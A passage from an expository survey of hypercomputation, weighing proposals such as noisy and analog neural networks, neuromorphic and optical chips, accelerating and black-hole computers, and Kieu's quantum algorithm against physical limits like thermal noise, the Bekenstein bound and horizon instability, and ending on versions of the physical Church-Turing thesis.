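Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, is usually small but occasionally very large. In *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* (1999), Maass and Sontag proved that it reduces the networks' power even further. A network with this noise can decide a language only if, apart from finitely many strings, membership depends only on the last few symbols of the input. For example, it can determine whether a string ends with 0 but not whether it begins with 0, while a finite automaton can do both.

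The network loses information about its past because every state can lead to every region of possible outputs. Whatever the current state, the next state has at least a fixed probability c of being drawn from one particular distribution that does not depend on the past. After r steps, an earlier difference can therefore change the probability of a yes answer by at most (1 − c)^r.

Suppose the network must be right 90% of the time. Its chance of answering yes must then be at least 0.9 for strings that begin with 0 and at most 0.1 for the others, a difference of at least 0.8. If c is 0.01, the largest possible difference falls below 0.8 after 23 steps, so the network can no longer meet this requirement. Choosing noise that gives a smaller c delays the failure but does not prevent it.

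In practice the delay can be very long. If a neuron stores one bit and only noise of more than ten standard deviations can flip it, the chance of a flip is about 10^-23 per step. At a billion steps per second, a flip would happen about once in several million years. The theorem therefore does not prevent engineers from building memory reliable enough for ordinary use, and digital chips have to cope with noise too.

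### Whether redundancy helps

Engineers can reduce noise by averaging the outputs of many identical neurons. If the noise in each neuron is independent, k copies reduce the typical error by a factor of √k. Each additional binary digit of precision then requires four times as many copies, and 20 additional digits require about a trillion. The theorem of Maass and Orponen also covers the enlarged network, which can store more than the original but still only a limited amount.

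Error correction restores a disturbed value to the nearest of a finite set of permitted values, as a digital circuit does when it treats every voltage in a certain range as 1. This can protect bits very well, but it discards the finer digits that an analog network would need to outperform a digital one.

Maass and Sontag use a related method to protect feedforward networks, in which signals never return to an earlier neuron, from noise. They multiply all the weights by a large factor, so the neurons' outputs are close to their extreme values and noise rarely changes the result. This method can make the chance of an error as small as desired because the calculation has a fixed number of steps.

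A network could escape the theorems if it grew with the length of the input. It could then use error correction to protect its memory. It could also obtain more digits of a weight by averaging a larger number of noisy readings, about 4^k for k digits. If the weight were uncomputable and the noise averaged out to exactly zero, the network could still compute something that no Turing machine can. This would require a physical quantity that stays fixed to an unlimited number of digits.

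## Analog chips and the number of digits a device can hold

A machine that stores real numbers exactly needs a physical quantity, such as a voltage, that carries infinitely many digits. Researchers in Munich have named two possible routes to such a machine: neuromorphic chips, which imitate networks of nerve cells, and living cells. Existing devices are far from this goal. Engineers have measured about 11 binary digits in one of the more precise analog memory cells.

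### What the Munich group claims

*Reliable AI* (Bacho, Boche and Kutyniok, 2023) presents hardware that represents real numbers accurately as a promising way past the limits of digital computers. Boche and colleagues apply this idea to image reconstruction in the 2025 journal version of their paper on exact machines. They write that neuromorphic devices may have strictly greater capacity than digital ones for solving inverse problems, and they cite progress at IBM, Intel and Samsung. Public funders of the research include Bavaria, through a project called Next Generation AI Computing, and the German research ministry, through a project on neuromorphic hardware.

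The same paper concedes that no BSS machine exists yet and that the model is unsuitable for judging current analog hardware. Boche and colleagues add in their work on transparency that random noise could prevent exact processing. They describe the expected energy savings as the main advantage of neuromorphic systems at present.

### Neuromorphic twins

A digital twin is a computer model of a physical system. Engineers continually update the model to match the system and use it to predict or control the system. In *Neuromorphic Twins for Networked Control and Decision-Making*, Boche, Böck and colleagues (2022) propose the neuromorphic twin, a hypothetical counterpart on exact hardware.

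Their example is an unstable system whose state a distant receiver must estimate from messages sent through a noisy channel. The estimation error must stay bounded forever, with probability 1. Whether this is possible depends on the channel's zero-error capacity, which is the number of bits per step it can carry with no chance of a mistake. If the system's state grows by a factor of 1.5 at every step, the task is possible when this capacity is above log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58, bits per step and impossible when it is below.

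Suppose the channel carries one bit per step and flips it with probability p. If p is 0, the zero-error capacity is 1 and the task is possible. If p is slightly above 0, noise could turn any message into any other, so the capacity is 0 and the task is impossible. Deciding whether the task is possible therefore requires testing whether p is exactly 0, which a BSS machine can do but a Turing machine cannot.

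But an engineer has to learn p by experiment, and no finite number of correct transmissions can prove that p is 0. If p is 10^-12, for example, the channel makes one mistake in a trillion transmissions on average. The objection about measured inputs therefore applies to the twin, whatever hardware it runs on.

The paper also considers a weaker goal, in which the system has no random disturbances and the estimate only needs to succeed with high probability. The relevant quantity is then the ordinary Shannon capacity, which allows a tiny chance of error, and a Turing machine is enough. For p = 10^-12, this capacity is less than 10^-10 below 1.

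Boche, Schaefer and colleagues (2022), in *On the Need of Neuromorphic Twins to Detect Denial-of-Service Attacks*, make a similar argument about radio jamming. "Detecting" an attack here means determining, from an exact description of a channel, whether a jammer could block all communication, rather than noticing an attack in progress.

For example, suppose a sender transmits x, a jammer transmits s, each is 0 or 1, and the receiver gets x + s. The jammer can imitate the sender, because a received 1 could mean either x = 1 and s = 0 or the reverse. A jammer who knows the code but not the message can then block all communication. Now suppose the channel turns the received 1 into 0 with probability ε when x = 0 and s = 1, but never when x = 1 and s = 0. By the theorem the paper uses, the imitation fails for every ε above 0, and the capacity jumps from 0 to about half a bit per transmission.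 Whether the sender can communicate therefore again depends on whether a number, here ε, is exactly 0. The paper proves that a BSS machine can decide such questions, but acknowledges that neuromorphic twins may not be buildable with present communication hardware, since they would have to store arbitrary real numbers.

### The conjecture about living cells

Boche and colleagues also hope for exact computation from biocomputing, which uses living cells to process information. *Biocomputation* describes how engineers can edit a cell's DNA so that the cell senses new inputs. The 2025 paper on inverse problems credits Grozinger and colleagues with the conjecture that the BSS machine is an abstract model of biocomputing and neuromorphic systems.

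Grozinger, Amos and colleagues do not state this conjecture in *Pathways to cellular supremacy in biocomputing* (2019). They write that computation in cells "appears to share some properties" with a group of unconventional models, and they cite eight, including the BSS machine. Where they name the BSS machine, they write that "physical laws forbid the existence of such an idealised computer".

Their case for cells rests on other features, such as the ability to adapt, work in parallel and use noise. They expect cells to be useful in changing environments, for example in cleaning up pollution, but not to outperform ordinary computers at discrete mathematics.

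Cells are also poor candidates for storing exact real numbers. Grozinger and colleagues point out that a cell's chemistry consists of random interactions between separate molecules. If a cell makes and destroys molecules of a protein independently of one another, and contains 1,000 on average, the count typically varies by about √1,000, or 32. The count can then represent only about 30 distinguishable levels, or 5 bits. Each further bit requires four times as many molecules.

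### Which neuromorphic chips are analog

"Neuromorphic" describes how a chip is organised, and many neuromorphic chips are digital, including Intel's Loihi 2 and IBM's TrueNorth and NorthPole. Loihi 2, introduced in 2021, has up to a million artificial neurons that communicate by brief signals called spikes. Each spike can carry a whole number of up to 32 bits. A Turing machine can simulate any of these chips exactly, so they cannot compute anything that an ordinary computer cannot.

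Analog in-memory chips store each entry of a matrix as the conductance of a memory cell. When the chip applies a voltage to a cell, the current through the cell equals the voltage times the conductance, and currents that flow into the same wire add up. A grid of cells can therefore multiply a matrix by a list of numbers in one step, without moving the matrix between memory and processor.

The conductance can in principle take any value in a range, but engineers can set and read it only to limited precision. In 2023, Mingyi Rao, Joshua Yang and colleagues reported memory cells with 2,048 distinguishable levels (11 bits), far more than many chips use. They did this by removing much of the noise that had blurred neighbouring levels.

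Optical computers use light instead of current. In 2025, Microsoft researchers described an analog optical computer in *Nature*. Tiny lamps represent numbers by their brightness, a panel of adjustable pixels dims each beam to multiply it by a weight, and light sensors add up the results. Electronic circuits process the sums and send them back to the lamps, so the signal circulates until it settles. The researchers tested the machine on tasks such as reconstructing a medical image. Their energy estimate for a larger version assumes 8-bit weights.

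Letting a signal settle keeps errors from growing without limit, but does not remove them. Suppose each pass replaces x with x/2 + 1, which settles at 2. Each pass halves the existing error. If noise adds a new error of up to 0.01 each time, the total can approach but never exceed 0.01 + 0.005 + 0.0025 + ..., or 0.02, and more passes do not lower this limit.

### How repeated correction adds digits

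A device can produce a more precise answer than its parts can hold if a more accurate calculation checks each result. Suppose an analog device has to solve 3x = 1, but it multiplies by 0.3 instead of 1/3. Its first answer is 0.3. The more accurate calculation finds the remaining error in the equation, which is 1 − 3 × 0.3 = 0.1. The device multiplies this error by 0.3 to get a correction of 0.03, which brings the answer to 0.33. The next round gives 0.333. Each round adds a correct decimal digit, even though the device's division never improves.

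This method, called iterative refinement, works only if something calculates the remaining error accurately. In 2018, IBM researchers used a digital processor for this step. The processor and nearly a million analog memory cells together solved a system of 5,000 equations.

In October 2025, engineers at Peking University reported in *Nature Electronics* a solver that uses resistive memory for both steps. One set of cells, each storing only 3 bits, finds a rough solution. Other cells help calculate the remaining error, with each precise number split into groups of a few bits. The solver inverted 16 × 16 matrices to 24-bit precision, roughly that of the 32-bit number format common in digital computers.

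The additional digits come from using more cells and more rounds. Eight 3-bit cells can together hold 24 bits, just as eight decimal digits can hold any whole number below 100 million. Digital computers get their precision the same way and can go well beyond 24 bits.

In a 2024 *Science* paper with "arbitrarily high precision" in its title, Wenhao Song, Joshua Yang and colleagues represent one number as a weighted sum of the values in several memory cells, setting each new cell to compensate for the errors of the earlier ones. "Arbitrarily high" means any finite number of digits the engineer chooses, which a Turing machine also provides. The BSS machine's advantage comes from comparing real numbers exactly, but a 24-bit device, analog or digital, cannot distinguish 0 from 2^-30.

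### Thermal noise in a capacitor

A single component could hold more digits if it were less noisy, but at any temperature above absolute zero, some noise is unavoidable. A capacitor stores a voltage as electric charge, and the random motion of electrons in the connected circuit makes this voltage fluctuate. According to thermodynamics, the average energy of the fluctuation is kT/2, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. A capacitor with capacitance C stores an energy of CV²/2 at voltage V. Setting the two equal gives a typical fluctuation of

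V = √(kT/C)

For 1 picofarad at 300 K, close to room temperature, this is about 64 microvolts. A 1-volt range therefore contains about 15,500 steps of this size, or about 14 bits. A designer who wanted to avoid frequent mistakes would space the levels further apart and get fewer bits.

When a switch disconnects the capacitor from the circuit, the fluctuation at that moment becomes part of the stored charge, so reading the capacitor repeatedly does not recover the intended voltage.

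Each further bit requires half the noise and therefore four times the capacitance. At 300 K and 1 volt, the requirements are:

| Bits | Capacitance (farads) | Stored energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.1 × 10^-12 | 6 × 10^-13 |
| 24 | 1.2 × 10^-6 | 6 × 10^-7 |
| 32 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 53 | 3 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^11 |
| 100 | 7 × 10^39 | 3 × 10^39 |

The Sun would need more than 270,000 years to emit the energy in the last row. Cooling the device from 300 K to 3 K makes the noise ten times smaller, which adds only about 3.3 bits.

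A digital memory avoids this growth by storing one bit in each capacitor. If an engineer splits 1 picofarad into 100 capacitors, each has about 0.6 millivolts of thermal noise, far less than the 1-volt difference between a 0 and a 1. The same total capacitance then holds 100 bits instead of 14.

An isolated capacitor also contains a whole number of electrons, so its charge cannot be adjusted in steps smaller than one electron. At 1 volt, one plate of a 1-picofarad capacitor holds about 6 million more electrons than it does when uncharged. Counting every extra electron would provide about 23 bits.

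### Measuring a quantity one digit at a time

Even if a physical quantity had infinitely many digits, a computer would still have to read them. Edwin Beggs, José Félix Costa and John Tucker have studied this problem by treating an experiment as an oracle. In their model, a Turing machine chooses the experiment's settings, waits for the result and uses it in its calculation.

In one of their experiments, the machine measures an unknown mass by firing test masses at it. Under Newton's laws, if a test mass m moving at speed u hits a stationary mass μ head-on without losing energy, its velocity afterwards is

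u(m − μ)/(m + μ)

A test mass continues forwards if it is heavier than the unknown mass and bounces back if it is lighter. The machine always sets the test mass to the midpoint of the remaining range, so each collision gives one more binary digit of the unknown mass.

The closer the masses are, the more slowly the test mass moves away. Suppose the unknown mass is 0.7 kg, the test masses arrive at 1 metre per second, and detectors stand 1 metre away on both sides:

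| Test mass (kg) | Direction | Digit | Time to detector (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Back | 1 | 6 |
| 0.75 | Forwards | 0 | 29 |
| 0.625 | Back | 1 | 18 |
| 0.6875 | Back | 1 | 111 |
| 0.71875 | Forwards | 0 | 76 |
| 0.703125 | Forwards | 0 | 449 |

The time per digit varies, but the minimum doubles with each further digit. The 30th digit takes at least 48 years. Test masses moving a million times faster would give only about 20 more digits in the same time. If a test mass exactly equals the unknown mass, it stops and neither detector ever responds. The experiment therefore cannot confirm that two masses are equal, just as a Turing machine cannot confirm that a number is 0.

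A machine that runs for polynomial time can read only a logarithmic number of digits. If the test masses contain random errors, the machine can decide the problems in the class BPP//log*, so it has essentially the same power as Siegelmann's networks with uncomputable coin probabilities. If the masses are exact, it can decide the problems in P/log*, which allows equally short advice but no random choices or wrong answers.

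A different experiment reads digits much faster by firing particles at a perfectly sharp wedge, which deflects them to one side or the other. Each shot takes about the same time, so the machine can read a polynomial number of digits and decide P/poly, as the networks with exact real weights can. But a real wedge is made of atoms. If it is 10 centimetres wide, one atom's width corresponds to about the 30th binary digit of the tip's position, and the tip has no definite edge beyond that digit. When Beggs and colleagues replaced the sharp tip with a smooth one, the time again grew exponentially with the number of digits. They conjecture that this is true of every reasonable physical measurement.

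The exponential measurement time does not rule out hypercomputation, because P/log* and BPP//log* both contain problems that no Turing machine can solve. Suppose the unknown mass in kilograms were s, the number whose kth binary digit shows whether the kth program halts. A machine could then use the collisions to read that digit, although each digit would take roughly twice as long as the one before. However, a kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, so changing any digit beyond about the 85th would change the mass by less than the mass of one atom.

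### The Bekenstein bound

The limits for capacitors and wedges depend on what the device is made of. Jacob Bekenstein proposed a more general limit in 1981, based on the physics of black holes. According to his bound, a sphere of radius R that contains a total energy E can hold at most

2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. The energy includes the mass of everything in the sphere. For 1 kilogram within a radius of 10 centimetres, the limit is about 2.6 × 10^42 bits.

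This is far more than any engineer could use, but it is finite. A device that could hold any real number between 0 and 1, and distinguish it from all the others, would exceed the limit. Grozinger and colleagues cite Bekenstein's paper when they write that the idealised analog computer cannot exist.

### Speed and energy

Analog hardware can be useful without exact real numbers. Moving data between memory and processor uses much of the energy in a digital computer, and analog in-memory chips avoid many of these transfers. Neural networks also tolerate low precision. For example, some language models work with about 4 bits per weight.

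The Peking University engineers estimated that their approach could process 1,000 times as much data per second as leading digital processors at the same precision, with 100 times the energy efficiency. Microsoft's researchers projected a similar energy advantage for their optical computer over leading graphics processors. Both teams' figures are estimates for larger or improved systems and still need to be confirmed on complete machines.

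The thermal-noise calculation may explain why analog devices are most attractive at low precision. The minimum energy stored in a capacitor quadruples with each additional bit, while the energy of a digital multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. Going from 8 to 16 bits therefore multiplies the digital energy by about 4 and the capacitor's by about 65,000. Engineers can avoid this increase by combining several low-precision cells, as the Peking University solver does, but each cell then stores only a few digits.

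A faster or more efficient chip could reduce the time or energy needed for some guarantees, such as a proof that requires a digital program to check many cases. But it would not make an uncomputable problem computable. A chip with a fixed number of components, each with finitely many distinguishable levels, has finitely many states. Even if noise makes it behave randomly, a digital program can calculate the probabilities of its possible results from a description of the chip, provided the numbers in the description are computable.

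## Machines that use infinite time, and quantum proposals

An exact machine needs a quantity with infinitely many digits. Other proposals use ordinary digital steps but let someone see the outcome of infinitely many of them. This would directly show whether a program halts, without an uncomputable constant. A few physicists have looked for uncomputable answers in quantum mechanics.

### Accelerating machines

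Suppose a Turing machine's first step takes one second and each later step takes half as long as the one before. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2, the machine completes infinitely many steps in two seconds. *Hypercomputation: computing more than the Turing machine* points out that this does not conflict with Turing's definition, because he never specified how long a step takes.

To decide whether a program P halts, the machine writes 0 in the first cell of its tape, simulates P, and changes the 0 to 1 if P halts. After two seconds, the cell shows the answer. The same method would settle Goldbach's conjecture or determine whether an AI agent could ever delete a file.

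If P never halts, the machine's rules do not determine its internal state or the position of its head after two seconds, because they give the state only after each step and there is no last step. The philosopher Oron Shagrir objected that the machine has no state to mark the end of its computation, according to *Hypercomputation: Towards an extension of the classical notion of Computability?* (2012). The first cell causes less trouble, because it changes at most once and we can assume that it keeps its value. But in the puzzle known as Thomson's lamp, someone switches a lamp on and off in the same rhythm, and nothing in the description determines whether it is on after two seconds.

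Infinite time Turing machines avoid the problem with an extra rule. After infinitely many steps, the head returns to the first cell, the machine enters a special state, and each cell holds 1 if it kept returning to 1 or stayed there, and 0 otherwise. The machine can then continue from there. This lets it check, for example, whether a program answers every possible request. The machine takes the requests in order, and writes 1 and then 0 in one cell each time it finds that the program answers the next one. After infinitely many steps, that cell holds 1 exactly if the program answers every request. According to *Infinite Time Turing Machines*, these machines still cannot decide their own halting problem.

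An accelerating machine would need unlimited speed and energy. Its 63rd step would last about 2 × 10^-19 seconds, less time than light takes to cross an atom. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E above its lowest level needs at least h/(4E) seconds to change into a clearly different state, where h is Planck's constant. Halving the time for a step therefore doubles the minimum energy. The 271st step would need more energy than converting the Sun's mass into energy would release.

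### A computer outside a black hole

General relativity offers a way to keep the computer at its normal speed. Two clocks that take different paths can measure very different amounts of time, especially near a black hole. A Malament-Hogarth spacetime contains a path on which a clock would run forever, and an event that can receive signals from every point on that path. The computer follows the endless path, while an observer travels to the event in a finite time by her own clock. By the time she arrives, she could have received any signal the computer ever sends.

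Etesi and Németi (2002), in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, proposed using a rotating black hole. In Kerr's solution of Einstein's equations, such a black hole has two horizons, at

r = m ± √(m² − a²)

where m is its mass and a its angular momentum per unit mass, both expressed as lengths. For a = 0.8m, the outer horizon is at 1.6m and the inner one at 0.4m. Nothing that crosses the outer horizon can return. The inner horizon contains the Malament-Hogarth event.

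The computer circles the black hole in a stable orbit and runs P. It sends one coded signal if P halts and no signal otherwise. The observer falls freely through the outer horizon on a path that avoids the ring-shaped singularity. If she reaches the inner horizon without receiving a signal, P never halts.

If she receives a signal, she can check that it is genuine by calculating when the computer sent it, based on its arrival time, and then running her own copy of P for that many steps. A black hole without rotation or electric charge would not work, because the observer would hit the singularity after seeing only a finite part of the computer's run.

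The arrangement would decide every semidecidable question. With two kinds of signal, it could also decide combinations such as whether P halts while another program does not. But the observer could never send the answer back to anyone outside the black hole.

### Blueshifted signals

Light from outside reaches the observer in ever shorter intervals of her own time as she approaches the inner horizon. This raises its frequency and energy, an effect called blueshift. If the computer sent signals at a constant rate, she would receive an infinite amount of energy. Etesi and Németi reply that a single signal carries only a finite amount. This is true, but the amount has no upper limit, because nobody knows in advance how long P will run.

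The size of the effect depends on the black hole. *Analog regular black holes and black hole mimickers for surface-gravity waves* (2026) states that disturbances near an inner horizon grow exponentially, on a timescale typically set by the black hole's mass. For a black hole of 10 million solar masses with spin a = 0.8m, Kerr's solution gives a timescale of about 66 seconds. Every 46 seconds or so that the computer waits before sending a signal therefore halves the time between the signal's arrival and the observer's crossing. A single photon of visible light sent after an hour would arrive with roughly the kinetic energy of a car in city traffic.

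If the observer had about 100 seconds left at the start, every signal sent after just under two hours would reach her in the last 5 × 10^-44 seconds before she crossed. This interval is the Planck time, below which current theories of space and time may no longer apply. Etesi and Németi acknowledge that their design might fail if no shorter time has meaning. The observer would then learn the result of about two hours of computing instead of an endless run. A black hole 1,000 times heavier would extend the computing time to about 12 weeks.

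*Relativistic Computers and the Turing Barrier* (Németi and Dávid, 2006) developed the design further. *A quantum-information-theoretic complement to a general-relativistic implementation of a beyond-Turing computer* (Wüthrich, 2014) discusses several of their ideas for making late signals readable. The computer could fly away from the black hole to lower the frequency of its signals, but this might require arbitrarily large amounts of energy. It could instead send a messenger after the observer, but if none had arrived, she would not know whether one was still on the way.

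Apart from these communication problems, Wüthrich considers the most serious obstacle to be that the observer cannot tell when she has passed the inner horizon, so she cannot interpret the computer's silence as an answer. Nothing at the horizon marks it, and her observations can never establish the overall structure of the spacetime she is in. She could watch for the sky to go dark, but the blueshifted light would kill her first unless the sources outside faded quickly enough. Regular messages that the computer was still running would also kill her.

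### The unstable inner horizon

Kerr's solution describes a black hole in otherwise empty space. In a real black hole, radiation disturbs the inner horizon. Streams of ingoing and outgoing radiation pass through each other there, and the gravity of their energy accelerates them further. Physicists call the resulting exponential growth mass inflation. According to *The Quantum Boundary of Black Hole Interiors* (2026), it occurs even if nothing falls in after the black hole forms, because the collapse leaves some radiation behind. Quantum effects generally add more flows of energy at the inner horizon.

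Etesi and Németi reply that the resulting singularity is weak. They cite Amos Ori's calculation that, in a million-year-old black hole of 10 million solar masses, gravity stretches an object by at most one part in 10^55 as it crosses the singularity. Work by Lior Burko and Ori also suggested that radiation's effects on the observer remain finite, although extremely energetic photons could create large numbers of particles.

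Later mathematical results support part of this reply. Mihalis Dafermos and Jonathan Luk proved that the metric, which defines distances and times, remains continuous up to the inner horizon after small disturbances. In *Non-linear instability of the Kerr Cauchy horizon near i₊*, Gurriaran (2026) proved that the curvature still grows without limit there, and that the metric's rate of change cannot stay bounded in any extension of spacetime beyond the horizon. His proof assumes that disturbances outside the black hole fade in a particular way, which he expects them to do in general. So the observer might not be torn apart, but Einstein's equations in their usual form no longer apply where she needs to receive her answer.

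Even in Kerr's undisturbed solution, the state of the outside world does not determine what happens beyond the inner horizon. Every Malament-Hogarth spacetime has such a gap in predictability. Roger Penrose's strong cosmic censorship conjecture proposes that realistic conditions never produce this gap. Whether the conjecture is true depends on how smooth a solution of Einstein's equations has to be, according to *The Strong Cosmic Censorship Conjecture* (Van de Moortel, 2025). If only sufficiently smooth solutions count, a proof of the conjecture would rule out Etesi and Németi's design in realistic black holes.

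### Memory, energy and the end of the universe

The computer needs unlimited memory as well as unlimited time. With n bits of memory, it has at most 2^n states, so a program that has not stopped after 2^n steps must have repeated a state and will loop forever. An ordinary computer could determine this by counting steps, so a black hole would not make any new problems computable if the memory were fixed. Wüthrich assumes unlimited memory and energy, and argues that known laws of physics permit this. But under the Bekenstein bound, a growing memory needs more energy or more space, and if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, only a finite amount of matter will ever be within reach.

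The black hole also has to last forever. A black hole of 10 million solar masses would evaporate in roughly 10^88 years, by Stephen Hawking's calculation. Németi and Dávid suggest that the computer could keep feeding it matter, and could also signal to the observer by changing the feeding pattern. Wüthrich notes that the supply of matter would run out unless the acceleration of the universe's expansion eventually slowed.

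Etesi and Németi distinguish what general relativity permits from what our universe permits. They point out that if the universe has a finite future, most Turing-computable functions could not be computed in it either. This defends their claim about general relativity, but a developer who wants a guarantee for an AI system needs a machine that works in our universe.

### Why standard quantum computers compute nothing new

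A quantum computer stores information in qubits. The state of n qubits is a list of 2^n complex numbers called amplitudes, one for each string of n bits. The square of an amplitude's absolute value is the probability of reading that string. Each operation multiplies the list by a matrix. For example, a common operation on one qubit turns the amplitudes (p, q) into

((p + q)/√2, (p − q)/√2)

The Hadamard gate turns the qubit state (1, 0), which always gives the bit 0 when measured, into about (0.707, 0.707), which gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. Applying the gate again restores (1, 0).

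A digital computer can do this arithmetic to any accuracy, so it can calculate the probability of every result. The calculation may be extremely slow, since 300 qubits have about 2 × 10^90 amplitudes, but computability does not depend on speed. Bacho and colleagues therefore conclude that quantum and classical Turing machines compute the same functions. The impossibility results for basis pursuit, the pseudoinverse and similar tasks apply to both.

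The simulation requires the numbers in the matrices to be computable. An uncomputable number in a matrix would act as hidden advice, like the uncomputable coin probabilities in Siegelmann's networks.

Quantum computers can still be much faster for some tasks, such as factoring large numbers. The gain is smaller for a general search, where Grover's algorithm needs about √N steps for N possibilities. Bacho and colleagues note that no quantum algorithm can do fundamentally better. For the 2^300 cases of a neural network with 300 ReLU units, Grover's algorithm would need about 10^45 steps.

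### Kieu's adiabatic algorithm

The physicist Tien Kieu claimed that a different kind of quantum device could solve Hilbert's tenth problem. The problem is to decide whether a given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in non-negative whole numbers. A method that always worked would also solve the halting problem.

*Quantum adiabatic algorithm for Hilbert's tenth problem* describes the method. Each unknown is represented by an oscillator that can hold any whole number of energy quanta. The experimenter sets up the system so that its energy equals the square of the polynomial. For two simple equations, the energies are:

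| Value of x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy for x² − 4 = 0 | 16 | 9 | 0 | 25 |
| Energy for x² − 2 = 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 49 |

The lowest energy is 0 if the equation has a solution, and at least 1 if it does not. To find this energy, the experimenter starts with a simpler system in its lowest-energy state and slowly changes it into the system that represents the equation. By the quantum adiabatic theorem, the system stays in its lowest-energy state if the change is slow enough. Measuring the number of quanta then gives a value of x to test in the equation.

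The difficulty is knowing how slowly the experiment must run. Kieu proposed repeating it with longer and longer durations until one result had a probability above 1/2. He argued that this result must be the lowest-energy state, so the method would always finish in a finite time with finite resources. He proved the rule for systems with two states and argued that it extends to the infinitely many states his method needs. Kieu's *Numerical simulations of a quantum algorithm for Hilbert's tenth problem* tested the method on some very simple equations.

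Warren Smith refuted the rule in a 2006 paper with counterexamples in which a state other than the lowest reaches a probability above 1/2. In a 2005 preprint, the mathematician and Turing biographer Andrew Hodges had already accepted Smith's result and criticised the proposal on more general grounds. Kieu replied that the counterexample he examined was a side effect of limiting the number of states, and that different parameters would remove it. In *An anatomy of a quantum adiabatic algorithm that transcends the Turing computability*, he had dismissed earlier resistance to his algorithm as "baseless prejudice".

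There is also reason to doubt that any change of parameters could fix the rule, because a digital computer could apply the rule itself. For any given duration, it can calculate the probabilities as accurately as required by including enough states, so it could try longer and longer durations until one probability was above 1/2. If Kieu's rule always worked, this program would solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which Matijasevich proved no program can do. So for some equations, the rule must either give a wrong answer or never give one.

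Without a stopping rule, the experiment might run for an unlimited time. It would also need unlimited energy and precision, because small equations can have very large solutions. The smallest solution of x² − 61y² = 1 with y above 0 is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980, so one oscillator would have to hold almost 1.8 billion quanta. If the device represented the coefficient 61 with an error of only 2 × 10^-17, the value of x² − 61y² there would change by about 1, enough to hide the solution. Other equations have far larger smallest solutions, and no program can calculate an upper limit on their size for every equation.

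## Whether physics rules out hypercomputers, and whether one could be recognised

Each proposed machine needs something unlimited, such as precision, speed, time, memory or energy. Ruling out all hypercomputers would take a general law about what physical devices can compute, because refuting these proposals one at a time leaves open designs that nobody has thought of yet.

### A thesis about people and a thesis about devices

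The Church-Turing thesis, which people often cite as such a law, originally concerned only what a person can calculate by fixed rules (Copeland and Shagrir 2019, *The Church-Turing Thesis*). In the 1930s, a "computer" was a clerk who did such calculations.

Turing based his argument for it on the limits of such a clerk. The clerk has finitely many states of mind and can see only a limited number of symbols at once. In one simple step, the clerk can change at most one symbol and shift attention only a limited distance. The symbols in view and the current state of mind determine what the clerk does next. A Turing machine can therefore imitate every step.

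The physical Church-Turing thesis is the claim that no physically possible device can compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. Wüthrich points out that it is logically independent of the original Church-Turing thesis, which is about what a clerk can compute with pencil and paper. A working black-hole computer would refute the physical thesis, but it would not show that a clerk could do the same.

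The physicist Michael Nielsen described a quantum measurement on a system that can be in any of the states 1, 2, 3 and so on. In state n, the result is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it does not. The mathematics of quantum mechanics allows this measurement, so Nielsen concluded that either the original thesis needs revision or some measurements that the mathematics allows are physically impossible. He preferred the second option. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* objects that the evidence for the original thesis concerns calculation by rule, so it cannot restrict the laws of physics.

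### Gandy's principles

Turing's argument does not cover all machines. In John Conway's Game of Life, for example, every cell of a grid changes at the same moment, however large the grid is. In 1980 the logician Robin Gandy, a former student of Turing, extended the argument to machines that work in discrete steps and leave nothing to chance. He proposed four principles, which say roughly that:

- Each state of the machine has a finite description in terms of its parts and their arrangement.
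- There is a fixed limit on how deeply parts can be nested inside other parts.
- One can assemble each state, in only one way, from small pieces of finitely many types.
- What happens in a small region depends only on a limited neighbourhood of that region.

The last principle reflects the physical assumptions that parts have a minimum size and signals have a maximum speed. Gandy proved that a machine obeying all four principles computes only Turing-computable functions. Since there are finitely many types of neighbourhood, a finite table can list what happens in each, and a Turing machine can work through the regions one by one.

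Most hypercomputers break one of these conditions. An exact machine has states with no finite description, and an accelerating machine breaks the limit on speed or size. The black-hole computer is harder to rule out because it consists of two ordinary machines. Shagrir and Pitowsky argue in *Physical hypercomputation and the Church-Turing thesis* that such a device may be a counterexample to Gandy's thesis. Gandy's proof concerns states a machine reaches after finitely many steps, but the observer learns the outcome of infinitely many.

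### Bold and modest versions

In 1985, David Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. A Turing machine cannot do this if physical quantities are continuous, because it cannot represent most real numbers exactly. Deutsch therefore proposed a universal quantum computer instead.

Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, distinguished "bold" versions of the thesis, which cover all physical processes, from "modest" ones, which cover only computing. He defended a modest version. By his definition, quoted in *On Computation* (2013), a process counts as a computation only if a finite observer can use it to obtain the desired values of a function. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, add a "super-bold" version:

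| Version | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | A Turing machine can compute every function that a physical computing system computes | A usable device that decides the halting problem |
| Bold | A Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any accuracy | A system that produces random bits forever |
| Super-bold | A Turing machine can answer every question about a physical system's behaviour | A digital computer with unlimited memory |

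Random bits are a problem for the bold version because a program can calculate their probabilities but not the bits themselves. Copeland also counts a digital computer with a random component as a counterexample to the modest version, while Shagrir does not. Shagrir is right by Piccinini's definition, since nobody can use coin tosses to obtain the values of a function they have chosen.

The super-bold version fails if a physical system can imitate a Turing machine with unlimited memory. In one idealised example, a particle bounces between mirrors in a square, and its position encodes the machine's tape. Deciding whether the particle ever enters a certain region then amounts to solving the halting problem. *Computability in Quantum Mechanics* calls this kind of non-computability "routine", because the system's state at any given time is still computable. Only the modest version matters to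 someone who wants a guarantee about an AI system.

Copeland and Shagrir conclude that all three versions are open. In their 2019 article they write that there is "not a shred of evidence" against even the super-bold version in the actual universe, but that it would be premature to call it true. The modest version also depends on what counts as computing. According to *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices*, Konstantine Arkoudas considers it a category error to study computability as a branch of physics, because computation involves interpretation, which is not a concept in physics. But once users have fixed how to enter a program and read the answer, the correctness of the answers no longer depends on interpretation.

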